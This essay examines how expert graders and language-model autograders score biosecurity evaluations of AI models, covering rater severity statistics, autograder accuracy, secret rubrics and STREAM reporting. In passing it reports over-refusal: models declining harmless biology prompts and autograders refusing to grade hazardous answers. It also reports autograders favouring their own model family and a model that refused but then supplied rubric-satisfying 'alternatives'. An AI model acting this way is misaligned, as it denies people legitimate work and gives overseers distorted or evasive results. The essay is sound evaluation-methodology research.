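| Panel | Old and new graders score the same anchors with the same rubric |
| Writing style | Graders score plain and polished versions of the same content |

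Ordinary anchors cannot detect the effect of fluent writing on scores, because their text stays the same from round to round. A panel that gives ten extra points for smooth prose will score the old anchors as it did before, so the check will show no drift. To measure the effect, an editor can rewrite some anchors in the style of a newer model without changing any technical step. For each response, half the graders would see the plain version and half the polished one, and the two groups would swap versions for the next response.

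Anchors also need to cover the range of scores that matters. The FUSE autograder's errors were much larger for some kinds of conversation than for others, and a human panel could drift unevenly too. Most of the anchors should therefore be near the threshold, with a few well above and below it.

Examinations offer a precedent for correcting scores in this way. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a state test in which second-year graders re-marked papers from the first year. The samples had about 1,200 pupils in the first year and 2,000 in the second. Adjusting for the change in graders altered which pupils counted as proficient.

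A small secret panel makes the method harder to use. Three experts who read a striking plan last year may remember it, and perhaps the score they gave it, which would make the standard look steadier than it is. Long intervals, many anchors and retiring some anchors each round all help. Grading the anchors also takes a lot of time. If a long protocol takes two hours to grade, 30 anchors take each grader 60 hours, nearly as long as grading all 33 protocols in Anthropic's virology trial. Short extracts that cover only a few rubric lines would be quicker to grade, but they would show little about how graders judge a whole plan.

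### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Anchors show how far the panel's average has moved. Many-facet Rasch measurement, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates the severity of each grader and the quality of each response at the same time, even when no grader has read everything. For a rubric with several criteria, each scored on a short scale, the basic equation is:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − β − α − τ_k

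P_k is the probability that a grader gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. θ is the quality of the response, β is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the grader's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step up to score k. The last four are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose the other terms cancel for a grader with a severity of 0, so that a score of 3 is as likely as a 2. For a grader who is one logit more severe, the odds of a 3 rather than a 2 fall to e⁻¹, or 0.37 to 1. This grader would pick the 3 27% of the time when choosing between those two scores. Software searches for the values that best fit all the scores together, and can then report the score each response would have received from a grader of average severity.

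The Council of Europe chapter applies the method to a German writing test, in which 18 trained specialists marked 307 essays on a four-level scale. Two of the graders, numbers 05 and 07, gave the same level to only 20% of the essays they had both read, although their scores had a correlation of 0.77. The analysis estimates their severities at 1.05 and −2.24 logits. This gap of 3.29 logits means that the odds of an essay getting the higher of two neighbouring levels were about 27 times as great with the more lenient grader as with the more severe one. Replacing one of them for poor agreement would have been a waste, since they ranked the essays in much the same way.

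The method works only if shared essays link all the graders, directly or through other graders. Two people marked each German essay, but that alone would have left the 17 regular graders in three groups of seven, eight and two, with no essays in common between groups. If one group gave lower scores, its members could have been stricter or their essays could have been worse. An eighteenth grader linked the groups by marking two essays from each of the other 17, which took 34 extra readings.

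A connection can still be very weak. With the variances from the yeast example, the estimated difference in severity between two graders would have a standard error of 8.4 points if they had graded two responses in common, and 2.2 points if they had graded thirty.

The same requirement applies across time. If the panels of 2025 and 2026 share neither graders nor responses, no statistical method can separate a stricter panel from a weaker model. A shared grader is a risky link, because that person may have drifted. The Council of Europe chapter mentions treating a grader as two people, one before remedial training and one after. The analyst can do the same with one expert in 2025 and in 2026, and link the two through anchors. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, takes this further and estimates a separate severity for each period,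 on the assumption that it will probably be close to the one before:

severity now = severity in the last period + a random change

The typical size of the random change differs from grader to grader, so the analysis shows which graders are steady. Each grader has to score several responses in every period. With little data, the analyst's prior assumption about how much graders drift strongly influences the answer.

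Small panels also give imprecise estimates of severity when each grader gives few ratings. In *Expert judgement of collaborative cloud classroom quality and its criteria*, five experts each gave about 27 ratings, and the standard errors of their severities were between 0.37 and 0.49 logits. Four of the experts were within 0.64 logits of one another, too close to tell who was actually stricter. In *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, a study of a test for managers, the standard errors for five graders were only 0.04 logits, and the graders clearly differed in severity. Cutting the error from 0.4 to 0.04 takes roughly a hundred times as many ratings. A rubric with many separately scored lines helps because one long protocol produces dozens of ratings, although ratings of the same protocol are not fully independent.

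The basic equation also assumes that each grader is equally strict on every criterion and uses the scale the same way as the others. The FUSE panel probably broke both assumptions, since its strictest expert seems to have been generous on innovation and never used the top of the harm scale. When Jin and colleagues stretched this expert's harm scores to the full range, the autograder's offset fell from 18.4 to 15.4 points, so part of the apparent gap between the autograder and the experts came from one person's habit. Analysts can add terms for such habits, and for a grader who is harsh on a particular model, but each added term requires more data. The analysis of the German test checked whether graders treated men and women differently. For the three graders whose results the chapter prints, the estimates rest on 24 to 111 ratings each and have standard errors of 0.21 to 0.42 logits, so only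 a strong bias would have shown.

Some hazard tests could not use this method. In the trial described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, a single expert applied the contractor's rubric to every participant's final protocol. This is a sensible way to compare two models, because the expert's severity applies to both. But it leaves no overlap between graders, so a later trial with a different expert could not be linked to this one unless the protocols the first expert graded had been stored as anchors.

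### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

In comparative judgement, graders read two responses and say which is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927. A strict grader thinks less of both responses and still picks the same winner, so severity has no effect. A common version of the model is:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the qualities of the two responses. If A is one logit better, graders should prefer it 73% of the time. From many such choices, software works out a position for every response on one scale.

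This method would suit the FUSE experts because they ranked the responses similarly and disagreed mainly about how high to score them. It also needs little training and avoids arguments about whether a mediocre answer deserves 10 or 15 points.

Comparing responses in pairs takes many comparisons because each choice carries little information. After 16 comparisons with responses of similar quality, a response's position still has a standard error of about 0.5 logits. Reaching that precision for 40 plans takes 320 comparisons, and the work is slow because no grader can keep 40 long technical documents in mind. The method is therefore more practical for short answers or single steps of a plan.

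A ranking also doesn't show whether the best plan would work, because graders can rank a set of plans even if all of them would fail. To use comparative judgement with a threshold, the developer has to include anchor responses that an earlier panel placed just above and just below the threshold. A new response that beats the upper anchors most of the time is then probably above it.

Fluent writing could be a bigger problem when graders compare two plans side by side than when they use a rubric. They will easily notice that one plan reads better, but a fatal error in the middle of that plan takes work to find. Graders would still need to check separately for critical failures, and they should do this first.

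### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to combine experts' estimates that gives more weight to experts who have been right before. Each expert first answers seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high value that they think it has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

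The organisers then compare the answers with the truth. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values should be below the low number, 45% between the low and middle numbers, 45% between the middle and high numbers, and 5% above the high number. (Calibration here means that experts' stated uncertainty matches how often they are right, not that graders share one scale.) Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can always be right by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below some cut-off.

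For example, two biologists each estimate the size of the balloon for ten yeast protocols that a school has already tried. The true sizes fall into the first biologist's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and into those of the second, who is overconfident, 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. Cooke's formula gives them calibration scores of about 0.83 and 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first biologist gets more than 400 times as much weight, and the second's estimates barely count.

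This severity is a problem for small groups, because with three experts the method can easily rely on just one and so lose the benefit of averaging. Luck also matters with only ten questions, since even a perfectly calibrated expert would score below 0.05 about one time in twenty.

Cooke's method combines estimates of quantities, so it doesn't apply directly to rubric points. It would suit the estimates of working days saved that Anthropic collects from its graders, or estimates of how likely a trained team would be to complete a certain step. Because nobody can carry out a weapons plan to obtain seed answers, organisers would have to use harmless laboratory work with known results and hope that experts who predict those results well also predict dangerous work well. This seems likely for practical laboratory technique, but much less likely for purchasing or logistics. Even so, ten harmless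 seed questions take an expert perhaps an afternoon, and the answers would be better evidence of that person's judgement than a doctorate is.

### Settling disagreements

When two graders disagree, someone has to decide on a final score. The Council of Europe chapter lists common practices, including averaging all the scores, using only those that are close together, and calling in a more experienced grader. McCaslin and colleagues note that some other research fields call their human graders adjudicators, and suggest that developers learn from that literature.

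In a structured adjudication procedure, the organisers set the rules before anyone has seen a score. Two graders score each response independently and cannot change their scores afterwards. If the scores differ by more than a set amount, or if only one grader finds a critical failure, the response goes to a third expert who doesn't know what the first two decided. That expert scores it and identifies the rubric lines that caused the disagreement. The organisers keep all the original scores, because agreement figures calculated after adjudication would greatly overstate how well the graders agreed.

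The adjudication workload depends on how far apart two graders' scores must be to trigger a review. With the yeast variances, the difference between two graders' scores has a standard deviation of 14 points. A limit of 10 points would send about half of all responses to adjudication, and a limit of 20 points about one in six. Concentrating on cases where the decision could change, such as when the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, takes less work.

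Adjudication needs a third person with the right expertise and clearance who hasn't already read the response, and a panel of three may not have one to spare. The adjudicator also has their own severity, which carries extra weight in disputed cases. If two graders from the same contractor overlook the same error, their scores match and the response never reaches the adjudicator. A developer can catch some of these cases by also adjudicating a random sample of undisputed responses.

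Each ruling by an adjudicator can also change the standard. If an adjudicator rules that "warm water" earns the point for step 3, graders will then award it, but earlier responses with the same answer will have lost that point. The organisers should record each ruling and its date, and have graders recheck the affected line in all earlier responses, including the anchors.

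## Can a language model replace or check the expert graders?

An autograder avoids some of the problems of small, changing panels. A tester can store the model, its instructions and the rubric, then score the same responses again a year later or let an auditor do so, without showing the material to another grader. Scoring is also cheap enough to repeat many times. But the scores are only useful if they match those of competent experts, and testers usually check this against the same kind of small panel that the autograder is meant to replace.

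### How an autograder works through a rubric

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has used autograders to mark long plans for laboratory work. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain the method in *Long-Form Tasks*, using the harmless task of making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants.

The rubric has levels from 0 to 10, and each level adds requirements to those of the level below. A plan that scores 5 or more counts as feasible. The autograder is instructed to reason through the levels in order, stop at the first requirement the plan doesn't meet, and return the highest level the plan has fully met. An excellent plan that lacks one essential component can therefore score 2, the same as a poor plan. To tell such plans apart, the autograder also awards partial credit from a flat list of the same requirements,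 worth one to four points each.

AISI runs the autograder ten times on each plan and reports the median. Like having a panel mark more responses, this removes most of the chance variation but not any consistent tendency to grade too harshly or too leniently.

AISI also had experts grade a small sample of the plans that the autograder had rated feasible. On the petunia task, the experts downgraded more than 70% of these plans. A common reason was that the rubric required plans to name the specific piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, while the autograder tended to accept a generic one. The experts were applying the rubric's wording rather than their own judgement. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the specific piece makes success much more likely. If it doesn't, the rubric was too strict and the autograder's more lenient grading did little harm.

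The autograder had passed 86% of the plans by the strongest model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024. If the experts' downgrades took 70% of those plans below 5, the true share would be about 26%. (Some downgraded plans may have stayed above 5.)

Checking only the plans that passed can never reveal a good plan that the autograder failed. Such plans probably exist, because the autograder gives a low score to any valid approach that the rubric's writers didn't think of. Failing a good plan is the more dangerous error in a hazard test, so experts should also read a fairly large random sample of failed plans. If they read 20 and agree with every fail, the autograder could still be wrong about up to 14% of the failed plans, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 plans.

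### RAND's two studies

In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an autograder to score 11 models on biological knowledge and on protocols for common laboratory techniques. They report that it reached "parity with human experts" in applying their rubrics, but they call the finding preliminary and want a more rigorous study. They also list step order and clarity as unresolved problems in rubric design. Step order is difficult because some steps can come in any order. For example, in an experiment where yeast inflates a balloon, a pupil can weigh the yeast or the sugar first, but must put the yeast in the bottle before attaching the balloon.

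The expert scores in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) come from three biologists with doctorates, who graded 48 responses without any training in how to grade. Each question had between 1 and 22 rubric items. All the responses came from Mistral-7B, a small model that is now very old. If an autograder matched the experts on these responses, that would be little evidence that it could match them on a current model's answers, which may be fluent and correct apart from one fatal error.

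Dev and colleagues, also at RAND, reused this set and three others to compare five ways of instructing an autograder:

- The single rubric method puts the whole rubric into one request.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- The list-of-items method asks about each item separately and adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition turns the rubric into a weighted tree of narrower criteria.
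- Prompt optimisation uses software called DSPy to try out different instructions and keep those that work best on practice examples.

They measure error as the average gap between the autograder's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. The headline result is that the single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker autograders that received the same plain rubric. This figure does not compare it with the other four methods or with human graders, so it shows the benefit of a stronger model rather than a simpler method. On a set of AI agents' attempts to order DNA, GPT-4.1 had an error of 3.8%, against 12.9% for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. On a general set of harmful requests, it had an error of 9.8%, against 34.6% for Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading.

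Comparisons that keep the model the same favour the simpler method. With GPT-4.1 on the harmful requests, criteria decomposition raised the error from 9.8% to 23.5%, metaprompting to 43.6% and prompt optimisation to 46.9%. Four of the five models had almost the same error with metaprompting, which suggests that they were giving nearly every response the same score. Elaborate instructions can make an autograder much less accurate, and a tester without expert scores might not notice.

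On the 48 biology responses, the best method depended on the model:

| Grader | Error, whole rubric at once | Error, one item at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Non-expert people | 18.7% | |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but the pattern makes sense. Smaller models seem to have trouble applying all of a long rubric at once, which larger models can do.

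The non-experts were three research assistants with at most introductory university biology. Each took about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. GPT-4.1 was more accurate on average, but once Dev and colleagues controlled for differences between individual graders, its advantage fell to 1.5 points and was not statistically significant. Their regression implies that one assistant had an error of about 14%, nearly as low as GPT-4.1's. If someone with so little biology can do this well, much of the grading must consist of checking whether a listed item appears in the response. An autograder that does this well could grade the ordinary rubric points, but the result is little evidence of whether it would catch critical failures that only a specialist would notice.

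The tester has to know how much the experts differ from each other to judge whether an autograder could replace one. With the variances from the yeast example, one more expert's score would differ from the average of three others by about 9 points out of 100. An autograder with an error of 12 points would be slightly worse than another expert. If the experts agreed more closely, the same autograder would be much worse than another expert. The test is simple even with three experts. The tester compares each expert with the average of the other two, then compares the autograder with the same averages.

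All of these models are now well behind the frontier, and a current one would probably make smaller errors. But Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, partly because many don't let the user turn off randomness. An auditor who reruns such a model will get slightly different scores, and should compare averages over many runs.

### Estimating the bias of people and models together

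Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present AISI's statistical model for estimating graders' biases at the same time as the quality of the models they grade. It is a close relative of many-facet Rasch measurement. Each score depends on a hidden quantity φ, which in one version is:

φ = overall average + grader's leniency + tested model's quality + favouritism

Favouritism is any extra leniency that one grader shows towards one model. A set of cut-points turns φ into a score:

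probability of a score above level j = 1 / (1 + e^−(φ − c_j))

where c_j is the cut-point between level j and the next. If φ for an expert is exactly at the cut-point for a feasible plan, the expert will pass the plan half the time. An autograder for which φ is 1.5 higher will pass it 82% of the time.

Detecting whether an autograder favours its own model takes at least two graders. Suppose autograders built on models A and B both mark yeast protocols written by those models. Autograder A gives model A's protocols an average of 70 and model B's an average of 60. This 10-point gap doesn't prove favouritism, because model A may write better protocols. But if autograder B gives them 64 and 62, the two gaps differ by 8 points, and at least one autograder is probably favouring its own model. Expert grades can show which one. If experts put model A ahead by 4 points, autograder A favours its own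 model by 6 points and autograder B favours its own by 2.

With several people and several autograders, the analysis estimates each grader's leniency and the average for each group. It pulls the estimate for a grader with few scores towards the group's average, which is useful when experts have little time. It also gives a range for every estimate and for agreement statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha. In one example, alpha was below zero, a sign of strong disagreement. It was much higher after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's leniency from the predicted scores, so most of the disagreement was about how high to score, not which responses were better. All the examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how biased real autograders are.

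The method can't make up for a weak panel. Dubois and colleagues treat the human scores as a kind of ground truth. If three experts all accept "warm water" on the yeast rubric, an autograder that requires a temperature, as the rubric does, will look too strict. Uncertainty about the panel's own severity also makes the estimate of the autograder's bias less certain.

Testers also tend to adjust an autograder until it agrees with their experts, as OpenAI did with a single biosecurity expert. The autograder then grades as strictly or leniently as that expert in every later round. This is arguably better for comparing two models than using a panel whose membership changes, but when scores are judged against a fixed threshold, any mistake in that expert's strictness affects every round.

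Harmless tests could provide a much larger panel of experts. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes 750 life science tasks with 19,020 rubric criteria and 453 expert reviewers. Comparing an autograder with hundreds of experts on tasks like these, before using it on a secret rubric, would give a good estimate of its general leniency and favouritism. The estimate may not carry over well to the secret rubric, since Pencharz and colleagues needed several rounds of changes to make their scores track the experts' and could reuse little of that work on new tasks.

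### Secrecy limits the choice of autograder

Autograders tend to give higher marks to responses from their own model family, to longer responses, and to certain styles and keywords, according to AISI's *LLM judges on trial*. The obvious remedy for favouritism is to use a model from another developer. With a secret rubric, this usually means sending the rubric and the hazardous responses to another company's servers. Dev and colleagues considered the rubrics for their two biology sets too sensitive to print, yet they ran most of their autograders on Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. That is much less risky than publication, but it does widen the circle of organisations that handle the material. (Secure computing hardware could reduce the exposure.)

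Some methods also create new hazardous material. To produce practice examples for prompt optimisation, Dev and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write new responses aimed at particular scores, including high ones. Optimisation did not help on the biology questions, where GPT-4.1's error was 12.2% with it and 12.0% without.

A developer can avoid sending anything outside the company by grading its model with another of its own models. However, a grader is most likely to favour a model from the same developer. Such favouritism makes the model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge, which at least errs on the side of caution, but safer on a test of safeguards. The FUSE autograder scored unsafe conversations far too generously even with no known relation to the models it graded.

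A model may also refuse to grade hazardous text. *BioTIER* (2026) presents a SecureBio test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. Refusal rates for the dangerous requests differed by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models. Grading a dangerous answer is different from writing one, but the grading request includes that answer, so a provider's filters may well block it.

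Refusals would make the measured rate of dangerous responses too low, because an autograder is most likely to refuse to grade the worst ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 responses are dangerous and the autograder refuses to grade 10 of those 20. Of the 90 responses it grades, 10 are dangerous, so the rate appears to be 11% instead of 20%. The tester should count the refusals and send those responses to an expert.

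Hosted models can also change without warning. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts in October and 57% in early November. An autograder that changed this much partway through a grading round would leave different gaps in the scores before and after the change. The provider may also retire the model, and then nobody can rerun the test.

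This drift is at least easy to check, because an autograder can rescore the anchor responses in minutes, and usually all the old responses as well. If the scores differ when the responses and rubric are the same, the tester knows that the autograder has changed.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, solves several of these problems. The tester can run it on an isolated computer, keep the same copy indefinitely, give it to an auditor and train it not to refuse. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but they are far stronger than the models in RAND's study. An open-weight model is probably the best default for a secret rubric, provided the tester has checked its grades against those of experts.

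### How SecureBio uses and reports rubric scores

SecureBio's schedule shows why outside testers need automatic scoring. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and submitted its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its tests, World-Class Biology, has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Each question has its own rubric listing what an answer must and must not include. SecureBio normally runs each question at least ten times, which gives at least 960 answers. At five minutes per answer, grading them would take an expert at least 80 hours.

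Experts do a different job in these assessments. For its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio had three of its scientists spend about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model to probe its knowledge and refusals. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, although it produces a description rather than a score that another grader could check.

According to the April report, SecureBio uses a model to apply a rubric to the planning task in a protein design test, and scores most of the other tasks by comparing the answer with a reference file or list. The report does not name the grading model or say how often it agrees with experts. The public summary for GPT-6.2 Astra does not say who or what grades World-Class Biology, and leaves the methods to a longer technical report.

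The April report scores GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World-Class Biology, plus or minus 0.6 points. This narrow range seems to reflect only variation between repeated runs. If each question were marked right or wrong, the choice of 96 questions alone would add a standard error of about 5 points, and the autograder's severity would add further error.

The later summary for GPT-5.6 Sol reports a score of 68%, which SecureBio puts about nine points above GPT-5.5. This implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, higher than the 53.2% reported in April. The April figure was for a pre-release version, so a change in the model, its settings or the treatment of refusals could explain the difference. So could a change in the autograder, which readers could check more easily if each report named the autograder and its version.

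SecureBio often reports scores that leave out refused answers. This separates a model's capability from its tendency to refuse, but the remaining answers may not be typical. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of one pathogen test, so its high score covers only the rest. Leaving out refusals can also hide dangerous content. GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every run of the planning task but often then gave an "alternative" that met many of the rubric's criteria.

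Autograders that only have to detect refusals face the same difficulty. For BioTIER, *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a majority vote of three models and counts a response as a refusal if it offers only general background or safer alternatives. It can take a specialist to judge whether the background is general, and all three models may miss the same hazardous detail.

SecureBio has published rules for what it discloses. It keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares scores on them with scores on the tasks it shares, to detect models that have learned the test. It does not give developers the solutions or scoring information for its private tests, and it reports only overall scores so that developers can't train for particular tasks. If it withholds something from a public report, it says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove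 confidential business information but not unfavourable results.

These rules protect the test from developers who might game it, but they also prevent developers from finding mistakes in the rubric. On the petunia task, AISI noticed a questionable requirement only because experts compared plans with the rubric line by line. An outside tester that keeps its scoring private has to arrange such checks itself, preferably with experts who did not write the rubric. It could then publish how many answers the experts checked and how often they agreed with the autograder.

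## What can outsiders not check when the rubric is secret?

SecureBio can have experts review its scoring because it holds the rubrics. Everyone else has to rely on what a tester publishes, but a secret rubric rules out only some ways of checking a score.

| Check | What it takes | Can outsiders do it if the rubric is secret? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalculate the statistics | Each grader's score for each response | Yes |
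| Grade the same responses again | The responses, the rubric and an expert cleared to read them | Only a cleared reviewer can |
| Repeat the test on another model | The test, its graders and access to the other model | Yes, through whoever holds the test |
| Judge whether the rubric measures the danger | A description of the threat, and for some questions the rubric itself | In part |

### Recalculating and regrading

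Suppose a school tests an AI model on the yeast task. Three graders mark four of its protocols on the 100-point rubric, and the school announces an average of 58, just below the 60 that it would find worrying. It also publishes the scores:

| Protocol | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 66 | 64 | 50 |
| B | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 75 | 71 | 58 |
| D | 60 | 62 | 52 |
| Average | 62.25 | 61.75 | 50 |

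The announced average is correct, but two of the three graders scored the model above 60. If the school had averaged each protocol's median score, the result would have been 60.75. Readers can calculate this from the twelve scores, which contain no information about yeast.

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a chart with one dot for each red-team expert's rating, so readers can check the reported median uplift score of 2 for biology. They can't calculate how closely the experts agreed, because each expert rated a different scenario.

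Recalculation also can't reveal whether all three graders were too generous or missed the same error. To find that out, another expert has to grade the same responses, which the public cannot do. Redacted samples don't help much. The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, shows what a good one might look like, using a high-scoring answer with about 600 words of protocol steps blacked out. Readers can see the answer's length and structure, but even a virologist could not tell whether it deserved its score.

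AISI openly described the petunia task it used to explain its autograder, so any plant biologist can judge whether the rubric was right to insist on a specific piece of DNA. If the task had been hazardous, no outsider would have known that the requirement existed.

### Other models and the real danger

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would perform on another company's private test. For example, Ho and Berg could not say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, although they considered it about as capable as Claude Opus 4. Secrecy was only part of the reason, since outside testers often didn't get new models before release and companies may find it simpler to run tests themselves.

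A tester that owns a private test and has access to several companies' models can compare them without showing anyone the rubric. In April 2026, SecureBio had access to early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week, with the biological content filters switched off, and compared them with leading closed and open-weight models.

Repeating a test on an old or weak model is also a good way to check the test itself. If a model that knows little biology scores nearly as well as the newest one, the graders are probably rewarding something other than knowledge of biology, such as fluent writing. Repeating the test is easy with written answers, but much harder to justify with an uplift trial, which would need a new group of participants for every model.

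Sharing an autograder would make repeats even easier, but unlimited access to it would reveal the rubric. Someone could submit the same yeast protocol with water at 30, 34, 38 and 42 °C, see which version scored an extra point, and narrow down the range in step 3 with a few more attempts. Whoever holds the test therefore has to limit submissions and report averages over many questions instead of a score for each response.

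Outsiders can often judge from a test's format, without the answer key, whether it measures the danger at all. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, suggests asking what a test measured and which claims that supports. One of her examples is a test in which a model finds errors that someone has added to published laboratory protocols. A good score is not direct evidence that the model can help a person work out why a real experiment failed. Similarly, Ho and Berg could point out that trials based on written plans do not test hands-on skill.

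Other questions do depend on the rubric's content. Sceptics argue that access to laboratories and equipment is a major obstacle to making a weapon, and Ho and Berg could not tell how far Anthropic's planning trial covered it. A breakdown of the points by topic would have shown them. For the yeast rubric, the breakdown might be six points for materials, nine for procedure and five for measurement, which would not tell anyone how to inflate a balloon. A breakdown for a hazardous rubric would probably be just as safe if the topics were broad enough.

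But a breakdown would not show whether the rubric lines under each topic are the right ones. It may take someone who has the scoring rules and knows the subject to notice if they are wrong. For instance, outsiders know only from Anthropic's own disclosure that it is increasingly concerned that scores on one of its automated biology design tasks don't meaningfully indicate whether the designs would function, and that it plans to drop the task from future model reports.

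### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, from the threat a test relates to through to how the developer interpreted the results. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. A model report gets one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Developers get credit only for information in the model report itself, not for details that appear only in a separate paper about the test.

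Four of the criteria matter most for tests that people grade:

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric | Who wrote it, with their qualifications and affiliation | Whether anyone checked it, and how |
| Graders | Their qualifications and affiliation | Their number and how the developer recruited them |
| Process | The gist of the instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per response, and how they settled disagreements |
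| Agreement | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic, or a reason for having none and a description of the disagreements |

Developers who use an autograder have to name the model and any changes to it, describe its instructions, and state whether they compared its scores with those of experts or another autograder.

A developer that met these criteria would fill most of the gaps in what Anthropic has published about its graders. But the agreement criterion is too easy to satisfy. A developer gets half a point for stating that agreement was high, which means little if it doesn't name the statistic. A full point requires a figure, but McCaslin and colleagues accept a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. If one grader always scores 12 points higher than the other, their Spearman correlation is still perfect. A developer could therefore earn the full point without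 revealing a difference in severity that decides whether a model crosses a threshold. Requiring each grader's average score as well would reveal that difference.

A high STREAM score does not mean that the grading was good, because STREAM deliberately covers only the quality of reporting. In the sample text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for its process criterion, three graders disagree on 23% of questions, discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes, and exclude the 7% of responses on which they still can't agree. This account is clear and deserves full marks. But excluding those responses makes the panel look more reliable than it was, and experts may disagree most about unusual or sophisticated answers, which a hazard test most needs to keep.

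None of the criteria asks for individual scores. Even with a perfect STREAM score, a developer could leave readers unable to recalculate the statistics.

The first version of the standard is also written mainly for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Uplift trials and red teaming are the formats that rely most on expert graders and secret rubrics. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the standard's criteria to apply to these formats too, but don't consider the criteria sufficient for them.

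### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. These reports were among the most detailed at the time. Each contained useful details the others lacked, but all three had gaps.

Every company's reporting was weak on examples of test material and on how testers had prompted and equipped the model. None fully explained what combination of results would have changed its conclusion, although Anthropic did give thresholds for individual tests. Reed and colleagues suspect that security concerns discouraged developers from publishing example questions, and recommend redacting the sensitive parts. They also note that publishing a single question creates much less risk of contamination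 than publishing a whole test.

The comparison left out uplift trials and red teaming, so it cannot show how well the companies reported on the experts who graded weapons plans.

All three authors had helped to write the standard, but they applied it carefully. For most tests, two of them independently rated each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the ratings and settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote. (For lack of time, only one of them made the initial ratings for Gemini.) They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them, and published their reasons in a spreadsheet alongside the paper. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the ratings. Readers who disagree can open the same model report and rate it again, which they couldn't do if the rubric were secret.

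Their paper also has an example of how much a scoring rule can matter. OpenAI's o1 and the newer o3 tied at 59% under one rule, but scored 35% and 44% under another. Someone who saw only the tie would conclude that o3 was no more capable, and would miss the nine-point gain under the other rule, which is about a quarter of o1's score.

Two models can get the same score even when one knows more. Suppose each question lists several statements about yeast, two of them true. If picking any one true statement earns credit, a model that knows one fact per question does as well as a model that knows both. The second model scores higher only if credit requires picking both. Expert grading involves a similar choice between reporting average points and reporting how many protocols avoid a critical failure.

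Neither kind of rule is wrong in general, but developers should state which one they used and, if they can, also give the result under the other. This takes a sentence or two and reveals none of the answers.

Reporting has become more detailed since 2025, but not much more detailed about graders. Anthropic's September 2026 account of its rice exercise would probably not earn even half a point under STREAM for graders, process or agreement. Anthropic calls the graders independent domain experts but does not give their specific qualifications or affiliations, say whether they were blinded, or report how closely they agreed. The exercise was a form of red teaming, so STREAM doesn't strictly apply, but the missing facts would be just as useful to a reader.

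### What the critics object to

Most of the critics accept the developers' conclusions but object to the evidence. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in putting stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, but complained that readers had to take so much on trust. Automatically marked question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The other tests came with too little detail for outsiders to tell what they measured.

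Outsiders sometimes need only a little more information, as one of Ho and Berg's examples shows. In its planning trial, Anthropic defined a significant additional risk as a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet, who averaged 25%. That put the threshold at 125%, which no result could have reached if scores stop at 100%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether scores had that limit, because Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores.

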